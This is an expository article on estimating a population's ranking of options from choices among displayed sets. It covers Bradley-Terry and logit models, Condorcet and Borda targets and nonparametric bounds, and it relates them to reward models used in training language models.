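# Learning a population's ranking of options from choices among displayed sets, and what this means for learning from human comparisons

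## The problem and the concepts it needs

Preference learning from choices is a statistical method for estimating how a population ranks a set of options. A researcher shows each person a few of the options, records which one they pick, and infers the ranking from many such picks. Market researchers use the method to study products. AI developers use a version of it to train language models on people's judgements of which answer is better.

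Suppose a company has three lamp designs, A, B and C, and money to manufacture one of them. It shows each visitor to its website two or three of the designs and records which one the visitor clicks. Real polls of this kind are called crowdvoting, and they motivate *Learning to Select and Rank from Choice-Based Feedback* (Yang and Feng, 2024). An earlier paper, *Robust Learning of Consumer Preferences* (Feng, Caldentey and Ryan, 2022), formulates the company's task mathematically as the problem of choosing which designs to show to which consumers in order to find the favourite with high probability from as few clicks as possible. The number of clicks matters because survey participants usually want payment and a slow poll delays the product. A company that plans to launch several lamps may want the whole ranking, which takes more clicks.

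### Options, display sets and choice probabilities

Each thing that the company wants to rank is an *option*. The options that one visitor sees together form a *display set*. A *choice probability* is the chance that a person drawn at random from the population picks a given option from a given display set. It belongs to the option and the set jointly, so a design has no single popularity figure, only a figure for each set in which it appears. Here are the choice probabilities of an invented population:

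| Display set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 65% | 35% | – |
| A and C | 75% | – | 25% |
| B and C | – | 60% | 40% |
| A, B and C | 50% | 35% | 15% |

One way to explain such numbers is to assume that the population consists of types. In *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022), each type of consumer has a fixed ranking of all the options and picks the displayed option it ranks highest. The table above comes from five types: 25% of visitors rank the designs A, B, C; 25% rank them A, C, B; 25% rank them B, A, C; 10% rank them B, C, A; and 15% rank them C, A, B. Each type always makes the same choice from a given set, but the company still sees noisy picks because it cannot tell which type will arrive next. Real people are also inconsistent in their own choices. With one pick per person, the company cannot separate this inconsistency from disagreement between people,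 and a choice probability covers both.

The company sees only clicks, not the table. If it shows A and B to a hundred visitors, it might count 58 picks for A, or 71. Clicks may also differ from purchases. Betancourt (2026) warns in *Discrete Choice Modeling* that people may choose differently in a hypothetical question than in a shop, and that the number and order of the sets they see can also affect their choices.

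In every row of the table A does better than B, and B better than C. An order that holds in all display sets in this way is a *consensus ranking*, and not every population has one. (A is also the Condorcet winner, since it beats each rival in a pairwise majority vote, and it has the highest Borda score, the chance of beating a randomly drawn rival.)

### The Bradley-Terry and multinomial logit models

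Three designs give four display sets and five free numbers, one for each pair and two for the full set. Ten designs give 1,013 display sets and 4,097 free numbers. No company will estimate all of those separately, so people usually assume a formula that relates them.

The *Bradley-Terry model* gives every option a score and makes the outcome of a pair depend only on the difference between two scores. With a and b for the scores of A and B:

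P(A from {A, B}) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The last expression is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of 0.62 gives 65%, the figure for A against B in the table. Adding the same amount to all the scores doesn't change the probabilities, so the analyst can set one of the scores to zero.

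For larger display sets the *multinomial logit model* extends the formula. People choose an option in proportion to the exponential of its score:

P(option i from set S) = exp(score of i) / (sum of exp(score) over all options in S)

If C's score is set to 0, B's 60% against C gives B a score of 0.41, and A's 65% against B gives A a score of 1.02. The exponentials of the scores are 2.79 for A, 1.5 for B and 1 for C, which add up to 5.29. The model therefore predicts that visitors who see all three designs will pick A 53% of the time, B 28% and C 19%. The population in the table picks them 50%, 35% and 15% of the time. For A against C, the one pair not used to set the scores, the model predicts 74% and the table has 75%. An analyst who checked only pairs would find an almost perfect fit and miss the seven-point error for B in the full display.

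Applying the same formula repeatedly, first to choose a winner and then to choose again among the rest, gives a probability to every complete ranking. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the Plackett-Luce model.

L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of paired comparison in 1927 that used the normal distribution. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published theirs, which uses the logistic distribution, in 1952, unaware that Ernst Zermelo had used the same model for chess tournaments in the 1920s. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula for larger sets from an axiom about choice.

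### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The seven-point miss occurs because the multinomial logit model always has a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the odds of A over B are exp(a − b) whatever else is on display. The invented population violates this property. The odds of A over B are 65 to 35, or 1.86, when A and B are the only options displayed, but 50 to 35, or 1.43, when C is added. The odds fall because every visitor who picks C from the full set has A as second choice, so C takes its whole share from A.

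Luce's axiom states the property precisely: the probability of picking an option from a smaller set must equal its probability in the full set divided by the total full-set probability of the smaller set's members. For A against B, this gives 50/85, or 59%, but the table has 65%. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives a short proof that choice probabilities obey the axiom exactly when the multinomial logit formula generates them from some set of positive strengths (the exponentials of the scores). Bradley-Terry is the two-option case of this formula. Using the formula for all display sets therefore means assuming the axiom.

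In the standard counterexample, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. Independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps the odds of car to blue bus at one to one, and the two buses are equally attractive, so the model predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. The predicted share of drivers thus falls from a half to a third, though one would expect the drivers to keep driving and the bus passengers to split between the buses. Betancourt, who works through the example for general odds, adds that the model's prediction could be reasonable if the second bus shortened the wait or freed up seats.

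Another derivation of the formula shows where it goes wrong. In this derivation, each visitor adds a random amount to the score of each option and picks the option with the largest total. If the random amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the picks follow the multinomial logit model. The independence assumption is doubtful because a commuter with an unusual dislike of the blue bus will dislike the red one as well, and a visitor who likes one lamp will probably like a near copy of it.

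The property is still useful. When it holds, as Betancourt notes, the choice probabilities for the full set determine those for every smaller set, and an analyst can pool answers from different displayed sets.

### Parametric and nonparametric models

A *parametric* model fixes a formula for the choice probabilities and leaves only a few numbers to estimate. Fang and colleagues note that the pairwise probabilities of n options amount to n(n − 1)/2 free parameters, which Bradley-Terry replaces with n − 1 score differences. For ten options, that means nine numbers instead of 45. The multinomial logit model uses the same nine to replace the 4,097 needed to describe choices from every possible set of two or more options. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) defines parametric pairwise models as those in which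 the probability that one option beats another is a known increasing function of the difference in their scores. The logistic function gives Bradley-Terry, and the cumulative bell curve gives Thurstone's model. Hamilton and colleagues report that these two models usually fit data about equally well.

A *nonparametric* model assumes general conditions rather than a specific formula. Yang and Feng assume that the population has a consensus ranking and that, in every display set, people choose a higher-ranked option more often than a lower-ranked one by at least a fixed factor, described by a separation parameter p. The lamp table meets both conditions, although no multinomial logit model reproduces it. A multinomial logit population also meets them if no two scores are equal and p is set to suit the closest pair. For pairs, Heckel and colleagues' ranking procedure works without any structural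 assumption about the pairwise probabilities, because it aims to recover the order of the Borda scores, which exists even if the population has no consensus ranking.

### Being right with a stated probability

Picks are noisy, so any finite number of them leaves some risk of error, and an experimenter has to decide how much to accept. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, distinguish two ways of doing so for the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an experimenter repeatedly samples from several sources of random reward. With a *fixed budget*, the experimenter chooses the number of samples beforehand and tries to make an error as unlikely as possible. With *fixed confidence*, the experimenter chooses an error tolerance, delta, and looks for a procedure that identifies the best source with probability at least 1 − delta while using few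 samples on average. That average is the procedure's *sample complexity*. Yang and Feng apply the fixed-confidence goal to choices. Their procedures consist of rules for which set to display next, when to stop, and what to recommend.

In a small example of this goal, the company has narrowed the field to A and B, shows both to every visitor, and stops as soon as one design is five picks ahead. This is the gambler's ruin problem, so the probability of error and the average number of answers have exact formulas. If 65% of the population prefers A, the company names the wrong design with probability 4.3% and needs 15 answers on average. A poll with a size fixed in advance would need about 30 answers to be equally reliable, because it could not stop early when the picks were lopsided. Waiting for a lead of eight reduces the error to below 1%, with an average of 26 answers, and waiting for a lead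 of twelve reduces it to below 0.1%, with an average of 40.

Cutting the error probability tenfold therefore takes only about a dozen more answers. Garivier and Kaufmann prove a general bound of this form for bandits. Under any strategy, the average number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/delta as delta shrinks, and the constant of proportionality depends on how hard the sources are to tell apart.

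Close races cost more because they take more answers to settle. If only 55% of the population prefers A, stopping at a five-pick lead gives the wrong result 27% of the time, and keeping the error under 5% takes a lead of fifteen and 136 answers on average. The company cannot know beforehand how close the race is, so to guarantee an error of at most delta with a fixed lead, it has to assume a limit on how evenly people split. Yang and Feng's definition reflects this by requiring the guarantee for every population that satisfies their conditions and for no others.

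### Passive and active collection

In *passive* collection, the researcher fixes all the display sets before the first answer arrives, as with a printed questionnaire. In *active* collection, the researcher chooses each new display set based on the answers so far. Suppose the company plans 300 answers, a hundred for each pair of lamps, and after 90 of them C is clearly behind. A passive design still uses 140 of the remaining 210 answers on pairs that include C. An active design can drop C and use all 210 to compare A and B. That is enough if the company only wants the favourite, but if it wants the whole ranking, it has to make sure of C's place before dropping it.

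Active collection also complicates the analysis. Fang and colleagues point out that statisticians often assume outcomes are independent given the comparisons, which implies that the choice of what to compare does not depend on how good the options are. An active procedure deliberately makes that choice depend on their quality, so its error guarantee needs a proof that accounts for this dependence.

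### Reward models

A *reward model* is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number that scores the answer. Developers use these scores to train a language model or to select among its answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to various language models. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer. For each such pair in the training data, the network scores both answers, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability for the person's pick. The training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the data. Like the lamp poll,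 this setup has people, displayed alternatives (here usually two), noisy picks and an order to recover. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) equates the distribution behind such preference data with the choice probability of the older literature. But the company has only three lamps and can show each of them hundreds of times, whereas a language model can produce endlessly many answers, most of which nobody will ever compare. The network therefore learns one scoring function for all pairs of question and answer, which, as Fang and colleagues note, can also score answers to new questions. As with the lamps, each pick records only a preference among the options shown. Lambert, in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on display, and that all of them may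 be wrong.

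## Deciding what counts as the population's ranking

In the lamp company's population, A came first, B second and C third in every display set, so any sensible definition of the population's ranking gives A, B, C. Other populations support two or three different rankings, each of which correctly summarises some of the choice probabilities. Researchers who don't decide beforehand which ranking they want to learn cannot tell whether their result is right, and may find they displayed the wrong sets.

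### Four possible targets

The *consensus ranking* is the order that holds in every display set. Yang and Feng try to recover all of it, or at least the top.

The *plurality* order ranks options by how often people pick them from the full set. The plurality winner is the option picked most often, as in an election where each voter picks one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins.

The *Condorcet winner* is the option that beats each rival in a pairwise majority vote. The same votes usually also give a ranking of all the options, which we call the pairwise order.

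The *Borda score*, an option's chance of beating a randomly drawn rival, averages its results over all its pairs. With n options,

Borda score of i = (sum of P(i beats j) over all other options j) / (n − 1)

A ranking by Borda score depends on the size of each majority, whereas the pairwise order depends only on which option wins each comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the choice between the two to an eighteenth-century argument between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, and reports that scholars still disagree about it.

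### A population with two opposite orders

Suppose 40% of people rank three lamps in the order A, B, C, 35% rank them C, B, A, and 25% rank them B, C, A. Each person picks the displayed lamp they rank highest.

| Display set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| A and B | 40% | 60% | – |
| B and C | – | 65% | 35% |
| A and C | 40% | – | 60% |

From the full set, people pick A most often, then C, then B. In pairs, B beats both rivals and C beats A, so the pairwise order is B, C, A, the exact reverse. The Borda scores side with the pairs:

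- B: (0.60 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.625
- C: (0.35 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.475
- A: (0.40 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.40

There is no consensus ranking, because no single order fits both the first row and the other three. The reversal happens because B is a compromise that nobody ranks last but only a quarter of people rank first, and people's picks from the full set show only their first choices. A has the most first choices, yet 60% of people rank it last.

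No number of clicks on the full display would reveal this. If the same three groups ranked the lamps A, C, B (40%), C, A, B (35%) and B, A, C (25%), the full display would give identical percentages, but A would beat B by 75 to 25 and C by 65 to 35. Choices from pairs don't determine what people pick from the full set either. If 10% ranked the lamps A, B, C; 10% A, C, B; 20% B, A, C; 35% B, C, A; 20% C, A, B; and 5% C, B, A, the pairwise percentages would match the table exactly, but 55% would pick B from the full set, 25% C and 20% A. Unlike the original population, this one would have a consensus ranking, B, C, A.

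The target therefore determines which sets the researcher has to display. Finding the plurality winner requires choices from the full set of options, while the Condorcet winner and the Borda scores depend on choices between pairs. A consensus ranking is meant to hold across all the sets, so the researcher has to assume or check that choices from different sets are consistent with one another.

### When the targets coincide

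Under the multinomial logit model all four targets give the same order, because an option with a higher score gets more picks in every display set. For pairs alone, a much weaker condition makes the Borda order match the pairwise order. It is called *strong stochastic transitivity*, and Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, state it for any three options i, j and k:

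if P(i beats j) ≥ 1/2 and P(j beats k) ≥ 1/2, then P(i beats k) ≥ the larger of P(i beats j) and P(j beats k)

The lamp population of the previous section satisfies this condition because A beats C 75% of the time, which is more often than A beats B (65%) or B beats C (60%). *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), which credits the condition to psychologists, explains it intuitively: a higher-ranked option should do at least as well as a lower-ranked one against any third option. The resulting ranking agrees with Borda because if i ranks above j, then i does at least as well as j against every other option and also beats j directly, so i's average cannot be lower.

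Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model both satisfy the condition, because an option with a higher score has a larger score difference against every opponent. Heckel and colleagues point out that the Borda order therefore matches the model's order in both cases, and under strong stochastic transitivity generally. They use this to justify the Borda score as a target, since a researcher who aims for it is still aiming for the model's order if one of these models is true.

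The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The 40/35/25 population violates it, because 65% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, but only 60% prefer B to A. Its Borda and pairwise orders still agree.

The condition also doesn't restrict choices from larger sets. In a primer on Condorcet voting, Foley and Maskin (2025) describe an election in which 45% of voters rank the candidates Red, Purple, Blue; 25% rank them Purple, Red, Blue; and 30% rank them Blue, Purple, Red. Purple beats Red with 55%, Red beats Blue with 70%, and Purple beats Blue with 70%, so strong stochastic transitivity just holds. Purple is the Condorcet winner and has the highest Borda score, 0.625 against 0.575 for Red. But Red wins the plurality vote, and Purple comes last.

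The top option in a consensus ranking must be both the plurality winner and the Condorcet winner, because choices from the full set and from every pair must agree with the ranking. However, it need not be the Borda winner. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which one T-shirt design beats every other design 51% of the time. A second design beats the first only 49% of the time but always beats the rest, so it has the higher Borda score.

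A three-option version shows that this can happen even when the choices from every display set put the options in the same order. Suppose 52% of people rank the options X, Y, Z; 46% rank them Y, Z, X; and 2% rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y with 54% and Z with 52%, and Y beats Z with 98%. From the full set, 52% pick X, 46% pick Y and 2% pick Z. The consensus ranking is X, Y, Z, but the Borda scores are 0.53 for X, 0.72 for Y and 0.25 for Z. So a procedure for finding the top of the consensus ranking, like Yang and Feng's, should return X, while one for finding the highest Borda score, like Heckel and colleagues', should return Y. Both answers would be correct under their own definitions, and more data would not make them the same.

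The X, Y, Z population satisfies only *weak stochastic transitivity*, meaning that if a majority prefers i to j and a majority prefers j to k, then a majority prefers i to k. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) makes the same distinction between strong and weak transitivity: scores that average an option's performance can be used to rank options under strong transitivity, but not under weak transitivity alone.

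### Majority cycles

Some populations fail even the weak condition. Foley and Maskin give an example with three groups: 35% rank the options x, y, z; 34% rank them y, z, x; and 31% rank them z, x, y. Then 66% prefer x to y, 69% prefer y to z, and 65% prefer z to x. Each person's order is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle, so there is neither a Condorcet winner nor a consensus ranking. A procedure that runs until one option beats all the others may never stop.

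Here x wins under plurality, with 35%, and y wins under Borda, with a score of 0.515 against 0.505 for x. Supporters of Condorcet's criterion need an extra rule for such cases, and their choice of rule can change the winner. Foley and Maskin note that electing the option whose worst defeat is smallest gives x, while falling back on the Borda score gives y.

Cycles seem to be rare in political elections. Foley and Maskin studied 185 American ranked-choice elections between 2002 and 2022 in which no candidate had a majority of first choices, and report that all but two had a Condorcet winner. They explain this with a theorem by Duncan Black. If the candidates stand on a line from left to right, and each voter prefers nearer candidates to more distant ones on each side of their favourite, then the median voter's favourite beats every other candidate. It beats any candidate further right because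 more than half of the voters have favourites at or to the left of it, and the same argument works for candidates further left. The 40/35/25 population fits this pattern, with B in the middle.

It is unclear how far the electoral evidence extends to products or AI answers, which people may judge on several qualities at once. Jamieson and colleagues found no Condorcet winner in the pairwise probabilities they constructed from MSLR-WEB10k, a Microsoft dataset for ranking web-search results. Researchers comparing options like these should be cautious about assuming that a Condorcet winner exists.

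### Matching the target to the question

If the company will stock all three lamps and wants to know which will sell best, it should look for the plurality winner, because customers will choose from all three. In the 40/35/25 population, that is A, regardless of the pairwise results. Finding the plurality winner requires only one display set, the full set.

It is a poor guide to any other menu. The 60% who rank A last divide their picks between B and C, and if the company withdraws either of those, A loses to the other by 60 to 40. Borda noticed in the eighteenth century that the plurality winner can lose to every rival in pairwise comparisons. *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules and the Strict Condorcet* (2025) proves that an option that loses to every rival cannot be the Borda winner. Such an option scores below 0.5, and since the average score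 is exactly 0.5, some other option must score higher.

The Condorcet winner is more useful to a company that will make only one lamp. If it makes B, there is no other design that a majority would have preferred. The company still can't tell how many people would buy B, because no display set included the option of buying nothing. Foley and Maskin defend the criterion by appealing to majority rule, and add that a choice between two serious candidates should not depend on how voters feel about a third. A Condorcet winner remains the winner when any losing option is removed.

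The main objection to choosing the Condorcet winner, apart from the risk that none exists, is that a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. Jamieson and colleagues think their second T-shirt should clearly win. They also point out that small estimation errors can change the Condorcet winner when a contest is close to even, while the Borda winner is more robust.

The mathematician Donald Saari has a deeper objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains using one of Condorcet's examples. Of 81 voters, 41 prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. A also beats C, so A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the higher Borda score. Saari sets aside 30 voters who divide equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and three more who divide equally among the other three rankings. Each group forms a cycle, and Saari argues that its members cancel out. Of the remaining 48 voters, 20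 rank the candidates ABC and 28 rank them BAC, so he concludes that B should win.

The argument depends on whether the cyclic groups cancel out. They are balanced across all three candidates, but 20 of the 30 voters in the larger group prefer A to B, and someone who cares only about how A compares with B has no reason to ignore them.

The Borda score is suited to measuring how an option will do against an unpredictable rival. It always gives a complete order, apart from ties, but that order depends on which opponents the researcher includes. In the X, Y, Z population, a study of X and Y alone would put X first, with 54%. Adding Z, which only 2% of people pick from the full set, puts Y first. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) consider this sensitivity a particular problem for AI answers, because language models often produce many paraphrases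 of the same answer, and each one counts as another opponent. The sensitivity matters for reward models because fitting Bradley-Terry to comparisons tends to reproduce the Borda order.

Halpern and colleagues also describe the classic complaint that Borda's rule favours bland options. An answer that everyone finds acceptable can outscore one that many people love and many dislike. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A company that can sell only one lamp to an entire hotel chain may want the inoffensive one, but a company looking for a few devoted customers will not. The score also measures how many people prefer an option, not how strongly they prefer it, so a 98% majority may consist entirely of mild preferences.

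Foley and Maskin's own objection is that people can choose strategically. A supporter of X who has to choose between Y and Z can help X by picking Z, the weaker rival. Shoppers have little reason to do this, but employees who vote on their own team's design might.

The consensus ranking is the most useful target if it exists. A company that does not yet know which of its lamps will share a shelf can use one order to predict which will sell better in any combination, and it can use answers from sets of every size to find that order. The consensus ranking is also the easiest target to rule out, since one reversal in one display set is enough. A procedure that assumes a consensus ranking may not detect that none exists. With the 40/35/25 population, for example, an elimination procedure that starts from the full set will tend to discard B first.

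## Choosing how much to assume about how people choose

A company that knows which ranking it wants still has to decide what to assume about the choice probabilities. With a strong assumption, it can use answers from one display set to draw conclusions about another, so it may need fewer answers. But if the assumption is false, the conclusions may be wrong, and collecting more answers will not correct them.

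### From a full formula to almost no assumptions

The multinomial logit model, in which the scores determine every choice probability, is the strictest of the common assumptions.

Yang and Feng keep the idea of a common order but drop the formula. For a chosen number p between 0 and 1, the separation parameter, their *p-separable family* contains every population that meets three conditions:

1. People pick each displayed option with a probability above zero, and never pick an option that is not on display.
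2. The choice probabilities in each display set add up to 1.
3. There is a single ranking of all the options such that, whenever i ranks above j and a set S contains both, P(j from S) ≤ p × P(i from S).

In the original lamp population, the closest contest is between A and B in the full display, where A gets 50% and B gets 35%. The ratio of B's share to A's is 0.7, so the population belongs to the family for any p of 0.7 or more, but not for p = 0.6. A multinomial logit population belongs to the family if neighbouring scores are at least log(1/p) apart, which is 0.69 for p = 0.5.

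A higher p covers noisier populations as well as all those a lower p covers, so an analyst who is unsure can choose a high value and keep the guarantees, but the study will take longer. In the earlier two-option poll that stops at a fixed lead, suppose the error tolerance is 5%. Setting p = 0.5 assumes that at least two-thirds of people prefer the better option, and a lead of five picks is enough. Setting p = 0.8 allows for a majority as small as 56%, and the poll needs a lead of fourteen. If two-thirds of people prefer the better option, the poll takes 42 answers on average with p = 0.8, compared with 14 with p = 0.5.

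Farias, Jagabathula and Shah (2009), in *A Non-parametric Approach to Modeling Choice with Limited Data*, treat the population as a mixture, in any proportions, of customers with fixed rankings, like the five types behind the lamp table. They assume neither a formula nor a common order. Sturt (2021), in *The Value of Robust Assortment Optimization Under Ranking-based Choice Models*, notes that this approach covers every random utility model, which is any model that adds random amounts to the scores, such as the multinomial logit model.

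Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, but the shares of people choosing each option from every possible display set are determined by only 4,097 independent numbers. Very different mixtures of rankings can therefore produce exactly the same shares. Modelling a population as a mixture of rankings still excludes some behaviour. Under this model, anyone who picks A from a set also picks it from any subset that contains A, so adding a rival can never increase A's share.

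Heckel and colleagues assume the least about pairs, only that P(i beats j) and P(j beats i) add up to 1. This allows even a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 90%. No mixture of rankings can produce this cycle, because one person's ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so the three probabilities can total at most 200%. However, a table of pairwise probabilities does not specify anything about choices from larger sets.

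These assumptions cannot all be ordered from strictest to loosest, because a population can be a mixture of rankings without being p-separable, and vice versa. The 40/35/25 population is a mixture of rankings, but it has no consensus ranking and so is not p-separable for any p. Conversely, suppose 60% of people choose A when shown A and B, but adding C changes the shares to 70% for A, 20% for B and 10% for C. If A also beats C by 70 to 30, and B beats C by 60 to 40, the order A, B, C holds in every display set and the population is p-separable for p = 0.67. But no mixture of rankings can explain these choices, because adding C increases A's share. Marketing researchers call this pattern the decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive.

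*Comparison-Based Choices* (2017) lists several ways the display itself changes people's preferences, including the decoy effect and the compromise effect, which is a preference for options that are not extreme. Suppose A, B, C and D are lamps in order of price. B is the middle lamp when people see A, B and C, and C is the middle lamp when they see B, C and D. If people favour the middle lamp, B outsells C in the first display and C outsells B in the second, so there is no consensus ranking to find. If everyone always took the middle lamp, no mixture of rankings would fit their choices either.

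### Designing for the hardest population

An analyst who assumes p-separability does not know which population in the family will turn up. One response is to design the study for the least favourable one. Yang and Feng credit Feng, Caldentey and Ryan with identifying it. Its choice probabilities follow the *ordinal attraction model*. If a display set has m options, then

P(option in place k) = p^(k − 1) / (1 + p + … + p^(m − 1))

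where the places count only the displayed options. With p = 0.5 and three options, the probabilities are 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. With two options they are 0.667 and 0.333, whichever two the company displays. Each option is picked exactly p times as often as the one above it, so the population only just meets the third condition.

"Hardest" refers to a lower bound on the average number of answers needed to find the favourite by any procedure that is reliable for the whole family. The bound depends on how closely the population's choices resemble those of some other population with a different favourite. For two options, p = 0.5 and an error tolerance of 5%, the bound is about nine answers if two-thirds of people prefer A, and about five if 80% do. For a given p, no population has a higher bound than the ordinal attraction population. Yang and Feng derive their elimination algorithm's stopping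 rule from this case.

The formula looks artificial because A beats its nearest rival exactly as often as it beats the worst option. Feng and Tang (2022) show in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* that it can still arise from people who each have a consistent ranking. They start from the Mallows model, in which the population has a central ranking and rankings farther from it are less common. The probability that a person holds a given ranking is proportional to q raised to the power of its distance from the central ranking, where q lies between 0 and 1.

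The ordinary Mallows model measures distance by counting the pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite orders. Feng and Tang use the *reverse major index* instead. This looks only at neighbouring places. Whenever the option in place i ranks below the option in place i + 1 according to the central ranking, the distance increases by n − i, so disagreements near the top count more. With three options, the central ranking A, B, C and q = 0.5, the population looks like this:

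| Ranking | Distance | Weight | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 38.1% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.125 | 4.8% |

The weights add up to 2.625. Rankings that start with A have a total weight of 1.5, so A's share in the full display is 0.571. Rankings that put A above B have a total weight of 1.75, or 0.667 of the population, and the same is true for A above C and for B above C. These shares equal the ordinal attraction probabilities for p = 0.5. Feng and Tang prove that the match holds for any number of options and any display set, with q in the role of p.

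The proof builds a random ranking from the top down. After placing an option, it moves down the central ranking from that option's position, returning to the top after it reaches the bottom. Each remaining option it passes is q times as likely to be placed next as the previous remaining option. Induction over the places then gives the probability that a particular option is the first from the display set to appear.

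Oddly, people who put B first in this construction are twice as likely to rank A last as second, because the path from B reaches C before A. In the ordinary Mallows model, the ranking B, A, C would be twice as common as B, C, A, and 76% of people would rank A above C, instead of 67%. Feng and Tang argue that disagreements about the top places matter more in human preferences, but concede that they cannot say on theoretical grounds which distance is better. The population need not be typical to matter for worst-case design, as long as people with consistent preferences could produce it.

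Feng and Tang also tested the model on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They fitted it to the choices 4,000 people would make, either from the full menu or from three menus, and used it to predict the other 1,000 people's choices from other menus. It predicted these choices better than the multinomial logit model or an existing method based on the ordinary Mallows model. Feng and Tang caution that a model with one central ranking suits a population whose members roughly agree, and they fit mixtures of several such models to capture more varied tastes.

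In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) applied their ordinal model to training language models and compared it with direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on pairs of answers using the Bradley-Terry formula. For an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the ordinal model achieved a win rate of 48.7% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, against 40.2% for direct preference optimisation. After an adjustment for answer length, however, it did slightly worse, with 39.3% against 41.2%. These results are weak evidence about how people choose, because a reward model supplied the preferences and another language model judged the results. Tang and Feng also had to replace the model's abrupt dependence on order with a smooth function of the score difference, so the trained version was no longer purely ordinal.

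### Guarding against everything that past data allow

A company that cannot run a new study cannot use a worst-case study design. It may have only sales records from sets it has already displayed, and want to predict how a new set would sell. Farias and colleagues propose a cautious prediction, which is the lowest sales for the new set implied by any mixture of rankings that reproduces the past data.

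This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimise and the constraints are sums of the unknowns with fixed weights. The unknowns are the shares of people who hold each ranking. The shares must not be negative, must add up to 1, and must reproduce the observed choice probabilities.

Suppose the lamp company has shown only pairs and knows from exact win rates that A beats B 65% of the time, A beats C 75% and B beats C 60%. The mixtures of rankings that fit these figures give A between 40% and 65% of the full display, so the cautious prediction is 40%. The multinomial logit model predicts 53%, which is closer to the true figure of 50% in this case, but only the cautious method shows how wide a range the data allow. For the 40/35/25 population, exact knowledge of the pairs still allows A's share of the full display to be anywhere from 5% to 40%.

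For ten products, the program already has millions of unknowns. Farias and colleagues convert it to its dual, an equivalent problem with one unknown for each observed figure plus one more, and one constraint for each ranking. They solve the dual using a random sample of the constraints. This is fast and worked well in their experiments, but leaving out constraints can make the predicted minimum higher than the true one.

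They tested the method on 16 months of small SUV sales at car dealers in the American Midwest, covering 14 versions of the cars and 203 different sets on dealers' lots. They used it to predict the probability that a visitor would buy any of the cars in a set left out of the fitting. With 90% of the sets available for fitting, the average relative error was 35%, compared with 43% for both the multinomial logit model and a mixture of such models. With half the sets available, the errors were 37%, 46% and 47%, respectively. The cautious method reduced the error by about a fifth in both cases.

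The simplicity of the worst-case mixture may explain why the lowest possible figure is also accurate. Farias and colleagues prove that this mixture almost always contains at most one more ranking than the simplest mixture that fits the data. The number of rankings it uses grows with the amount of data, and they suggest that this protects it from fitting noise. The test was limited because the dealers did not record visitors who bought nothing, so the researchers had to estimate visitor numbers from the previous year's sales. They also tested predictions of total sales, which do not show how well a method would rank the individual cars.

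Sturt uses the same principle to choose what to display next. In one example, a firm has four products that cost $10, $20, $30 and $100. Offering the three most expensive products earned $25 per visitor, and offering all but the $30 product earned $35. Under one mixture of rankings that fits the sales data perfectly, offering only the $100 product would earn $70. Under another that fits equally well, it would earn $30, which is less than the $35 the firm already makes. Offering the $20 and $100 products together would earn at least $36 under every mixture that fits.

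A guaranteed gain of one dollar is small beside a possible gain of $35, and often no gain is guaranteed. Sturt proves that if each past set consisted of all the products above some price, no new set can be guaranteed to earn more than the best past one. For such cases, Sturt calculates the highest revenue consistent with the data. If this is barely above current revenue, the firm can keep its present set, but if it is much higher, trying new sets may be worth a temporary loss.

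### What a formula saves

A company that can collect new answers might still prefer a formula in the hope of needing fewer of them. Heckel and colleagues examined this hope for pairwise comparisons. Their algorithm recovers the Borda order, provided that no two options tie. The user first decides which boundaries matter. A single boundary after first place means finding the favourite, and a boundary after every place means finding the full ranking. The algorithm then works in rounds:

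1. It compares each option that does not yet have a place with an opponent drawn at random from all the other options, including those that already have one.
2. It divides each option's wins by the number of rounds so far. Because the opponents are random, this fraction is an estimate of the Borda score.
3. It assigns an option to a group once the option's estimate is clear of those on the other side of each relevant boundary by a margin of 4α, where α = √(log(125n log(1.12t)/δ) / t) after t rounds with n options and error tolerance δ.

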